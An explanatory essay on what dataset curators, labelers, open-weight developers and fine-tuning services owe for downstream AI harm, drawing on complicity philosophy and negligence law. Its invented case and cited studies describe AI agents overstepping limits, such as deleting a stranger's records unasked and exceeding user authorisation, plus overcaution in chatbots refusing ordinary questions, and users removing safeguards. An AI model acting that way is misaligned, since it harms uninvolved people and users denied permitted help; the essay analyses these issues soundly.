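# What dataset builders, data labelers, open-weight releasers and fine-tuning services owe for harm done further down the AI supply chain

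## Who the upstream contributors are and what each of them controls

An AI supply chain is the network of people and organisations whose data, labour, models and services go into an AI system. Few firms now build such systems alone. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical product, an app that writes up doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and a second adapts it with patient data from two hospitals. If the app harms a patient, at least four organisations will have contributed to the product, and the one that trained the original model may not know the app exists.

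Position in the chain is relative. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced links among about 9,700 organisations through news reports, press releases and company blogs. They count one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that the other needs for its AI work. A firm that adapts models is therefore downstream of the model's developer and upstream of its own customers. Chipmakers and cloud companies are upstream too by this measure, but disputes about harm mostly concern the contributors who shape what a system does. They fall into four groups:

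- dataset curators, who collect, filter and publish training data;
- data labelers, who tag, rank or write examples for a model to learn from, and the labelling firms that employ or contract them;
- developers who publish a trained model for anyone to download;
- fine-tuning services, which adapt an existing model to a customer's data.

A downstream user is anyone who builds on, deploys or uses what these contributors supplied. Lawyers, researchers and philosophers disagree about what the contributors owe to a stranger harmed by a downstream user or by the system itself.

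### How a model is made and handed on

The AI supply chain starts with a data curator, who gathers text or images, usually from the web and in enormous quantities, and removes duplicates and some harmful or private material. The curator then publishes the files, or sometimes only a list of where they are stored. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the people who define a dataset from those who host its contents, because a website's owner may host part of a dataset without knowing that the dataset exists.

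A developer then pretrains a model on the data. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of patterns but has not yet been trained to answer requests well.

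Much of that shaping depends on labelers. They write sample answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the labelling firm passes the results to the developer. Further training then rewards the model for the kind of answer that people preferred. (Labelers also tag raw data before pretraining, and machine-made examples now replace some of their work.)

The developer next decides whether to keep the model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or to publish them. Publishing the weights makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it. The download usually comes with a licence, and often with a model card, a short document on the model's intended uses and limits.

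Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behaviour. Anyone with the weights and some computing power can do it, but many firms hire a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this as joint production, in which the provider supplies the model and the machines, and the customer supplies data and knowledge of its own trade. The customer gets either a new set of weights or access to a model that stays with the service.

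The last step is deployment, when somebody connects the model to an interface, filters and perhaps tools such as email or a file system. A system that can use tools to pursue a goal with little supervision is an agent. Names for the parties vary (the EU's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider"), but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) has a useful term, "recipient", for a person who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

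### One invented case in two versions

Suppose a charity collects public web text and publishes it as a free dataset. A company pretrains a language model on it, buys ratings of the model's answers from a labelling firm, trains the model on those ratings and publishes the weights. A fine-tuning service downloads the weights, trains a copy of the model on a customer's business letters and runs the tuned model on its own machines for the customer to use over the internet.

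In version A, the customer is a fraudster who uses the model to write messages that trick people out of their savings. In version B, the customer is honest and sets the model up as an agent to tidy the customer's files. The agent finds that it can also reach a shared database and, without being asked, deletes a stranger's records there.

Version A is misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses the model to cause it. The model need not be faulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse can occur while a system follows its user's instructions, so making it follow instructions more reliably does not protect against misuse.

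Version B is misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that neither the model's maker nor its user intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for harm that a system causes "knowingly" against its developer's intent. The paper interprets knowing very broadly, but it classes unwitting harm as a mistake. The wider sense suits questions of responsibility better, because it would be hard to establish what the agent in version B knew about the records, and the stranger has lost them either way.

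Version B is plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, turned them into 286 test tasks and ran four models on them in a simulated environment. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when a tester had planted malicious content (17.6%). The 19.2% figure does not estimate how often accidents happen in daily use, because the tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and many of the oversteps hurt nobody. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports one alleged accident outside the laboratory, in which the coding agent Claude Code wiped out a developer's work. That developer was running the agent, whereas the stranger in version B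 never chose to run one.

In version A, each contributor can point to a person who chose to do wrong and whose act comes between their work and the loss. They can't do so in version B, because the customer set a goal and the agent picked the means. Reed and colleagues think this ability to pick the means is what makes agents hard to foresee and control. Attention then turns to whoever shaped the agent's behaviour, including the people who rated its answers.

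Precautions against one kind of harm can also make the other more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current AI alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems far more capable than the one in the invented case, but that case shows the same tension on a small scale. Ratings that reward doing exactly what the user wants, and nothing more, would help to prevent version B but would not hinder the fraudster.

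"Owing" something to the stranger can mean having a legal, professional or moral duty. Courts and regulators enforce legal duties. The most important here is the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, which depends largely on whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm. Professional duties come from the accepted standards of an occupation or research field, and employers, journals and colleagues enforce them. A moral duty holds whether or not anybody enforces it. If the charity ignored an email warning that its dataset contained scam scripts, it might break no law, yet fall well below what other dataset researchers expect and be morally at fault even if the email never came to light. However, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), Widder and Nafus showed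 in 2023 that engineers tend to see critical ethical responsibilities as belonging to others in the chain.

### Knowledge, control, gain and correction

For any kind of duty, much depends on what a contributor knew about later uses of its work, what it could control, what it stood to gain, and whether it could fix problems after handing the work over.

| Contributor | Knows of later uses | Controls | Gains | Can correct afterwards |
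|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset curator (the charity) | Very little; knows the contents as far as it has checked them | What goes in, what it filters out, the terms of use | Reputation, grants, its mission; seldom sales | Can publish a cleaned version, but cannot reach copies or models already trained |
| Labelling firm and its labelers | The firm knows its client; a labeler may know only the task | Quality of the ratings, within the client's instructions | Fees for the firm, pay for the labelers | Only through the client |
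| Open-weight developer (the company) | Test results and known failures; not who downloads the model or why | Training, built-in refusals, whether to publish | Adoption, standing, custom for paid products | Can publish a new version, but cannot recall the old one |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer and its examples; often the live use | Whom to serve, what to train on, access to the tuned model | A fee, often for continued use as well | Can retrain, suspend or shut off a model that it still hosts |

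Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know how the models fail. Parties along the supply chain also share little of what they know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on how much they disclose, and the average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and what happens to a model after release.

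Tracing a model back up the chain is no easier. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the reusers traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The samples are small, and most of the people invited did not answer. Still, the result suggests the customer in the invented case would probably never learn of the charity's dataset.

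Control and income do not always go together. The charity has full control over what it publishes but earns nothing when others use it, so it has no income to pay for insurance against what they do. A labeler is paid but follows someone else's instructions and may have no say in what the ratings are used for. The fine-tuning service has continuing income and control, at least while the model stays on its machines.

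The contrast is sharper when a model needs correcting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used records from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, to count 146 descendants of a single IBM model across five generations. If IBM repaired the original, that would not change the descendants.

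Publicising a fault in a model doesn't always stop developers from using it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe, for instance because loading the file could run hidden code. Software projects still referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%), and developers had fine-tuned 419 new models from the flagged ones. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. These references show how poorly warnings reach developers, though they don't show that anyone was harmed. Sheh and Geappen contrast this with food manufacturing, where batch numbers let a supplier who learns of contamination alert every factory that bought the ingredient.

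Terms of use also get lost as models move downstream. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the application's licence dropped restrictive clauses from the model's licence.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to harm into stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Once the charity and the company have published, they can do little to stop or correct harm. Their main options are to take care before release or to compensate strangers who are harmed afterwards.

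### How an upstream choice limits later builders

If later builders could cleanly undo whatever they inherited, an upstream contributor could fairly say that the rest was up to them. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues tested a version of this on small image classifiers. They trained base models to tell land birds from water birds, with a penalty for letting the background of the photograph sway the answer, a stand-in for unfair treatment of a social group. Each model minimised

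prediction error + α × unfairness,

where a larger α makes the fairness constraint stronger. They then fine-tuned each base model on new photographs with a separate penalty of its own, varied both strengths and the definition of fairness, and trained over 10,000 models in all.

Stronger upstream constraints left the later builder with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The upstream choice of fairness rule also affected the range of possible results more than the later builder's choice did. The mathematical analysis shows that a later builder can reverse the upstream constraint, but only by doing worse on other aims. Fine-tuning in the experiment adjusted only the final layer of each network, and someone who retrains a whole language model can change more of the model.

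The same team examined what happens when each firm in a chain explains its own model's decisions and passes the explanation on. With d models in the chain, the bound on the error in the final explanation grows roughly as C to the power d − 1, where C is a constant that depends on the models and on how noisy each explanation is. So a firm at the end of a long chain may be unable to explain accurately why its system harmed someone, even if every supplier answered its questions.

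Upstream precautions also burden honest users. The stakeholder study by Hopkins and colleagues gives the example of a shop whose customer-service chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the developer of the underlying model had blocked those topics. In the invented case, the company could train its model never to write demands for payment. That would hinder both the fraudster and small businesses chasing unpaid invoices, until somebody further down the chain removed the refusal by fine-tuning.

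## Moral responsibility for what other people do with one's work

The charity, the labelers and the company in the invented case never meant to hurt anyone. The argument that they share responsibility for the fraud in version A runs as follows:

1. The contributor's work made the harm possible, or made it easier.
2. The contributor knew this could happen, or should have known.
3. The contributor could have avoided it at reasonable cost.
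4. So the contributor shares responsibility for the harm.

The first premise alone would make nearly everybody responsible. Both the school that taught the fraudster to write and the electricity company made the fraud easier. Adding the second premise would still leave the electricity company responsible, since it can be sure that some of its customers are criminals. The third premise excuses the company, because it has no practical way of telling who they are, and cutting off the whole town would do more harm than the fraud.

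### Causing, enabling and taking part

People can contribute to somebody else's wrong in very different ways, and philosophers disagree about which of these count as complicity.

Christopher Kutz starts from the wartime bombing of Dresden. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew caused the firestorm, and 999 aircraft would have killed just as many people, according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay about one of his talks. Each airman could therefore truthfully deny having made a difference, but Kutz holds them all accountable because they intentionally took part in what the group did. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses another of Kutz's examples, an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. On Kutz's view, the engineer takes part in the company's aims by continuing to work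 with it, even if the engineer dislikes them.

This account fits people who work inside an organisation or closely with a customer, such as the staff of a fine-tuning service. It fits the open-weight company poorly, because the company shares no project with a fraudster it has never heard of. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would relax Kutz's condition to require only knowing participation, but publishing a file still looks more like supplying a stranger than joining in what the stranger does.

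In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs the distinction between participating in a wrong and contributing to one. In their 2017 précis of the book, they call people who commit a wrong together "co-principals" and hold each fully responsible for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, is not complicit.

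*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, applies these categories to technology. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses without joining in them, and may not be to blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A fine-tuning service that knowingly trained a model to write scams would be in the consultants' position, while the charity is much closer to the researcher.

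The guide also gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice bears:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here R stands for how voluntary and well informed the contribution was, B for how bad the wrong was, C for how central and close the contribution was, and S for how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the way they combine has implications for blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and bears no blame. A contributor with no wish to help the wrongdoer (S = 0) can still be blameworthy. Because B and C multiply, a remote contribution to a massacre may be worse than a close contribution to a petty theft. This matters for models that could help someone do very serious harm.

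Complicity requires a wrongdoer, so it does not cover version B, where nobody meant any harm. The three premises can still apply there. But if the company trained the agent carelessly, it committed a wrong of its own rather than sharing in someone else's.

### What a contributor should know, and at what cost

*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) takes three minimum conditions for complicity from Lepora and Goodin. The contribution must be voluntary and not accidental, and the contributor must know that they are contributing and that what they contribute to is wrong, or be culpable for not knowing. The paper, which is about fertility clinics, distinguishes a doctor who could and should have known that a treatment was useless from one whose supplier had hidden the evidence.

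The charity can predict that somebody will commit fraud with a model trained on its data, but that is about as much as the electricity company knows, and it gives the charity little to act on. If the charity received an email warning of scam scripts, it could no longer plead innocent ignorance. There are also risks that nobody upstream could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until someone uses the finished system.

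The burden of preventing misuse varies just as widely. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports an interview with a developer who had worked on tools for detecting whether a picture contains a face. The team removed the parts that would have made it too easy to build a system for recognising whose face it was. Anyone could still train such a system, but it would take more work. Honest users lost little by this, and far less than if the team had withheld the tools altogether.

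Even when all three premises hold, Stanbury and colleagues call complicity only *pro tanto* blameworthy, meaning that it counts against a person but other considerations may outweigh it. The contributor then owes a response, such as challenging the practice, playing a smaller part in it, or openly declaring and justifying that part. Lepora and Goodin give the hard case of an aid agency that must supply a warlord to feed starving people. They think the agency may be right to do so but should still admit that it is contributing to a wrong.

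### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can seem that none of them is answerable for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes it within organisations, where teams and managers share decisions so widely that no single person can answer for them, and between organisations, through outsourcing and supply chains. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which every participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

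Part of the problem is finding out who did what, and better records would help. Another part is the mistaken idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that a hundred contributors carry a hundredth each. If ten people at the charity read the email about the scam scripts and each leaves it to the other nine, each has failed completely. Better records and a better theory of blame would still not resolve the cases that worry Reed and colleagues, in which every supplier took reasonable care and the harm came from the combination. By the argument from the three premises, nobody is at fault in those cases, so a stranger who deserves compensation needs some other ground for claiming it.

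### How developers place responsibility elsewhere

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI systems cause harm, but usually left others in the supply chain to deal with it.

Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is good engineering, but it also leads people to treat customers and suppliers as outside their concern. One interviewee, who worked far upstream, felt like the maker of a pipe-making machine that a customer had used to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who had published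 a translation demo disclaimed responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it, and left any bias in the translations for the client who eventually deployed them to handle. A researcher working for the military worried more about bias in weapons than about whom the customers would aim them at.

Some engineers did act on concerns about how their work would be used. A client asked one engineer's team to build "object tracking" for a garment factory, and in the client's videos she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have recorded their rests as idleness. The team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

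*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 11 men from one open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that swap one person's face for another's. The interviewees included programmers, moderators and users. The project publicly condemned non-consensual pornography and banned anyone who asked for help making it. But its licence let everyone use the code for any purpose, which the free software movement calls "Freedom 0". The project's leaders considered adding a filter against pornographic footage and a watermark to identify fakes, but rejected both because anyone could remove them. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports but tried not to read those details, because the reports helped improve the software.

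Neither study can show how common such attitudes are. The samples are small, Widder and colleagues picked the deepfake project partly because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and both papers predate ChatGPT. But the interviewees' reasons can still be judged as arguments.

### The main objections

One contributor to a deepfake project compared blaming the project to blaming the people who make paint and canvas. The comparison has some force for a general language model, since most of what people do with one is innocent. It has less force for face-swapping software. In a 2019 count cited by Widder and colleagues, 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography. A tool's design also makes some uses easier than others. Another participant admitted that most people who want to make such videos have no interest in how the software works, so a built-in restriction would stop many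 of them, though not the good programmers. Makers themselves decide how easy each use will be.

A second objection is that the company is not morally responsible for the harm to the victim, because the fraudster in version A acted freely and knew what the messages were for. But one person can be fully responsible for a harm while others also bear some responsibility. American regulators took this view when, as Hopkins and colleagues mention, they fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

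It is more plausible that helping with a harm counts for less than doing it. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* considers a doctor who could give a sex offender testosterone therapy, and grants that medical ethics, as doctors commonly understand it, gives less weight to complicity in at least some cases. It is much less clear whether the difference is large enough to settle what the doctor should do. Likewise, the fraudster's free choice reduces the company's share of the blame but does not remove it.

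Another defense is replaceability, the claim that someone else would have provided the same help. A leader of the deepfake project, discussing its likely use in an attempt to influence an election, said the people responsible would otherwise have found another app. This may be true, but people often say it too quickly. The alternative may be worse, harder to use or a year away, and several participants who called restrictions futile conceded that they would cause delay. Even where the claim is true, Dresden suggests that being replaceable does not clear a person who takes part. For people who only contribute, replaceability matters more when they are deciding whether to act than when their act is judged afterwards. Withholding something that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody, which is why marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do, is a common test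 for publishing a model. But a developer who has helped a fraudster has still contributed to the fraud, even if someone else would have helped instead.

The last objection is that one contribution among billions is too small to matter. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, examines the same thought about people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Suppose a shop reorders shirts only after every hundredth sale. Ninety-nine purchases change nothing, and one triggers an order for a hundred shirts. A buyer who doesn't know where the count stands should expect to cause

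1/100 × 100 = 1 shirt

to be made, the same as if the shop reordered after each sale. So a small chance of making a large difference can matter as much as a certain small one. Lawford-Smith accepts, however, that this does not condemn every purchase, because the real probability may be very low or the harm slight.

A single web page in the charity's dataset usually has only a minute chance of making the difference to whether a model gains some harmful ability. The people who write web pages also have no common project. They resemble the polluters whom Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, describes as causing "unstructured collective harm", where the usual basis for complicity is missing. But the charity chose all the billions of pages in the dataset, so the objection is a much weaker defence for it than for the people who wrote them.

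### Does responsibility follow control?

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, argues that each party should answer for what it controls: model developers for training and release, product builders for what a system may access, and users for deliberate misuse. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles a reported security flaw, but not for a fraudulent website merely because the site runs on its code. In version B, this principle would make the company responsible for the agent's tendencies, and whoever gave the agent access to the shared database responsible for that access.

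This is a sensible way to divide up duties, but if responsibility depended on control at the moment of harm, people could easily escape it by giving control away. The leader of a deepfake project complained that open-source licensing prevented the project from stopping misuse, but Widder and colleagues note that the same leader had helped to choose the licence. Similarly, being unable to control the car properly doesn't excuse a drunk driver, because the driver could have chosen not to drink.

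The comparison with drinking before driving is unfair in one respect, because drinking before driving has little to be said for it, whereas publishing code or weights lets others inspect them, adapt them and stop depending on a single supplier. Giving up control is often good, so doing it neither excuses nor condemns the contributor. The three premises apply to the moment of release, and they concern what the contributor could have known then and whether a safer way of releasing the work was reasonably available. The Drupal founder concedes the main point, writing that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release might be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. A programmer who joined the deepfake project later is in a different position from the leader, because the programmer had no say in the licence, which is now practically impossible to reverse without the consent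 of many anonymous contributors.

Control is also rarely all or nothing. Widder and Nafus suggest that developers ask what their work makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. The deepfake project's leaders could not take back their code, but they could still decide whom to help and what to build next. They were working to make the fakes more realistic.

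## Foreseeability in negligence law

A contributor can be morally to blame for a harm without owing the victim any money. Whether the strangers in the invented case could recover their losses from the charity, the labelling firm, the company or the fine-tuning service depends mainly on tort law, which lets people who have been wronged sue for compensation. Their most likely claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

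### Duty, breach, cause and scope

To win, the victim must establish four things besides the loss itself:

1. duty: the defendant owed a duty of care to people in the victim's position;
2. breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
3. factual cause: without that carelessness, the harm would not have happened;
4. scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause: the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless.

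In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), the Iowa Supreme Court considered the case of a couple who took apart a trampoline and left the pieces in their yard, near a road. A storm blew one piece onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. Loose objects beside a road are dangerous because drivers may hit them or swerve, so a jury could find the crash within the scope of liability. If lightning had instead struck a driver who stopped to move the piece, the couple's carelessness would still have been a factual cause of the injury, but the injury would have been outside the scope of liability because the risk of lightning is not a reason to tie down a trampoline.

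"Foreseeable" means different things at different stages of a negligence case. When judges use it to decide duty, they consider whole classes of people and conduct, such as householders and passing drivers. To decide breach, the jury considers how likely and how serious the harm would have looked to someone in the defendant's position at the time. Factual cause depends on what would have happened without the defendant's negligence, not on foreseeability. To decide scope of liability, the jury compares the harm that occurred with the harms a careful person would have worried about.

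Courts disagree about whether to consider foreseeability when deciding if a defendant owed a duty of care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds a court only if the court adopts it. Under section 7, courts presume a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and they consider foreseeability only at later steps of the negligence analysis. Iowa adopted this approach in *Thompson* (Sloven, 2015), but Steenson (2023) found that some states have expressly rejected it and others still use foreseeability to decide duty.

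The disagreement matters because judges decide duty, and can end a case there, while juries usually decide breach. Sugarman, in *Misusing the "No Duty" Doctrine in Tort Decisions*, complains that many American appeal courts find "no duty" when they have really concluded that the defendant was careful enough. Stapleton (2009) notes that the Restatement never defines "creating a risk". A court could conclude that the charity created a risk of fraud by publishing its dataset, or that it merely failed to prevent fraud, which under section 37 would normally mean it had no duty.

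The kind of loss is another obstacle. Negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage, and imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The victims in version A lost only their savings, and a court might doubt that the deleted records in version B count as property. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem" and suggests that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Such a duty could help the stranger in version B, but it would help the fraud victims in version A less, because there the model only wrote what a criminal asked for.

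### The Hand formula

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor should have kept someone aboard. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss, or more exactly the amount by which the precaution would reduce it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this as a definition of negligence. Jurors don't usually hear it either. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, simply tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. But the formula helps to show what they have to weigh.

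Suppose that for $200,000 the company could run extra tests and fix what they reveal, and that this would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 0.3% to 0.2%. The precaution saves, on average,

0.001 × $500 million = $500,000,

so leaving it out is careless. The verdict changes if the reduction is smaller than 0.04 percentage points, because 0.0004 × $500 million is exactly $200,000.

For a new model, nobody has the accident records that would settle which side of that line the company is on. Suppose its engineers think there is a 90% chance that the precaution cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, saving $50,000, and a 10% chance that it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, saving $2.5 million. The precaution is then probably a waste of money. Yet its average saving is

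0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $2.5 million = $295,000,

and leaving it out is still careless. If the engineers put the chance of the larger reduction at 1% instead, the average falls to $74,500 and the company may skip the precaution. Two honest experts could easily differ by that much, and the jury would have to choose between them.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the company could have reduced it. If a preliminary test would show which estimate was right, it would save the company a net $150,000 in the nine cases out of ten where the precaution isn't worthwhile. The test is therefore worth up to $135,000, and a company that declined to buy it for $20,000 would be careless for that reason alone.

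The burden of a precaution includes what other people lose because of it, as well as the defendant's expenses. If a company withholds a model's weights, the loss to honest users and researchers may be far larger than the company's own and even harder to estimate.

### When somebody else does the harm

Under section 19 of the Restatement, a person can be careless because their conduct "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) illustrate this with Owen, who gives his car keys to Duncan, knowing him to be very drunk. Duncan then runs somebody down. This is negligent entrustment, supplying a dangerous thing to someone whom the supplier knows, or should know, to be likely to misuse it. (Knowingly helping a wrongdoer is a separate ground of liability, called aiding and abetting.)

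Negligent enabling is broader and includes making it possible for someone the defendant never meets to commit a wrong. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 2005 proposal for a tort of "negligent enablement of cybercrime", under which software developers might be liable for leaving out reasonable security features. Goldberg and Zipursky think courts allow enabling claims only on limited grounds, and the Restatement's commentary is cautious. It treats selling cars and guns as ordinary commerce, and mentions rulings that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a licence. Another comment, which appears in a 2013 Iowa Supreme Court opinion, is that people have less reason to expect crime than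 carelessness.

English law is more reluctant still. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), three officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and seven of the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty, largely because they had control over the boys. Lord Reid added that the original carelessness remains a legal cause of the damage only if the third party's act was "very likely to happen". Somebody will very likely use a popular open-weight model for fraud, but the company that released it has no control over the fraudster comparable to the officers' control over the boys. English courts don't generally impose a duty merely because a stranger's crime was foreseeable.

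American states differ partly because two accepted principles conflict. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text, includes a New Hampshire opinion that sets the general duty to avoid exposing others to unreasonable risks against the rule that private persons need not protect others from crime. Courts that start from the first principle will send more cases to juries. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reads sections 7 and 19 as creating a duty not to unreasonably increase the risk of criminal attack. But courts worry about exposing whole industries to claims, and some have protected gun makers even from claims about foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect states to divide over AI developers as they have over gun makers.

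The older name for a later act that ends a defendant's responsibility is *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that misuse now tends to have this effect only if it was unforeseeable, and that AI companies' own public warnings make many kinds of misuse hard to call unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer should be able to defend itself by blaming a user for "jailbreaking" a model (getting round its safeguards with cleverly written requests) only if the attack was sophisticated and the safeguards were adequate. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, and this may still be foreseeable even if the safeguards were strong.

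### The invented case in court

Even if a court accepts both losses as kinds that negligence law protects against, the claims against the charity would be weak. In version A, the email about scam scripts made fraud foreseeable, and deleting the scripts might have taken an afternoon. But a model trained on billions of ordinary pages can write a persuasive letter without having seen a scam, so the victims would struggle to show that the scripts made any difference. In version B, it is hard even to name a precaution the charity neglected, since nothing in its web pages suggested that an agent would delete records.

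In version A, the labeling firm is unlikely to be liable unless its labelers were rewarding obvious scams. In version B, its liability depends largely on the work it took on. If the task was to rate an agent handling files, a careful labeler would mark down a deletion nobody had asked for, and a firm that let labelers approve answers without reading them would be in breach. The stranger would then have to show that those ratings, rather than the rest of the training, caused the deletion. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work but not for that of independent contractors, so the firm's liability could also depend on how it hires labelers.

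In version A, the claim against the company is negligent enabling. Fraud was foreseeable, but most users have honest reasons for wanting persuasive letters. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model makes sending emails so easy that it helps a criminal spread malware, and thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. If the fraudster would have done just as well with another model, the release was not a factual cause either. The legal standard is more lenient here than the moral argument about replaceability, under which someone can contribute to a wrong that would have happened anyway.

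In version B, the company's position depends on where the agent's tendency to delete things came from. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer who supplies weights to a university, which then carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the developer should not be unless it had some reason to suspect the university would be careless. By the same reasoning, the company has a good defence if the tuning made the agent delete things. The stranger has a much better claim if the original model already overstepped its instructions in tests and the company published it anyway. Because the weights are public, the stranger's expert can run the original model and compare it with the tuned one.

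The fine-tuning service is more exposed to liability in both versions. It dealt with the fraudster directly, so negligent entrustment fits it better than anyone else. If the customer's "business letters" asked pensioners for their bank details, the service had a warning much like Owen's, and if it noticed such messages later, it could have shut the model off. If the letters looked ordinary and the service made sensible checks, it was probably not careless. In version B, it could have tested whether the tuning had made the model more likely to take risky actions, at least if it knew the customer wanted an agent. The customer may bear part of the loss for leaving the shared database accessible to the agent.

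### The case for negligence

Many scholars would rather make AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer would then pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. If a developer were liable whenever a user misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would train its model to refuse questions about doses far too often. A general subsidy for AI companies would not help, because the developer would still have the same reason to refuse those questions.

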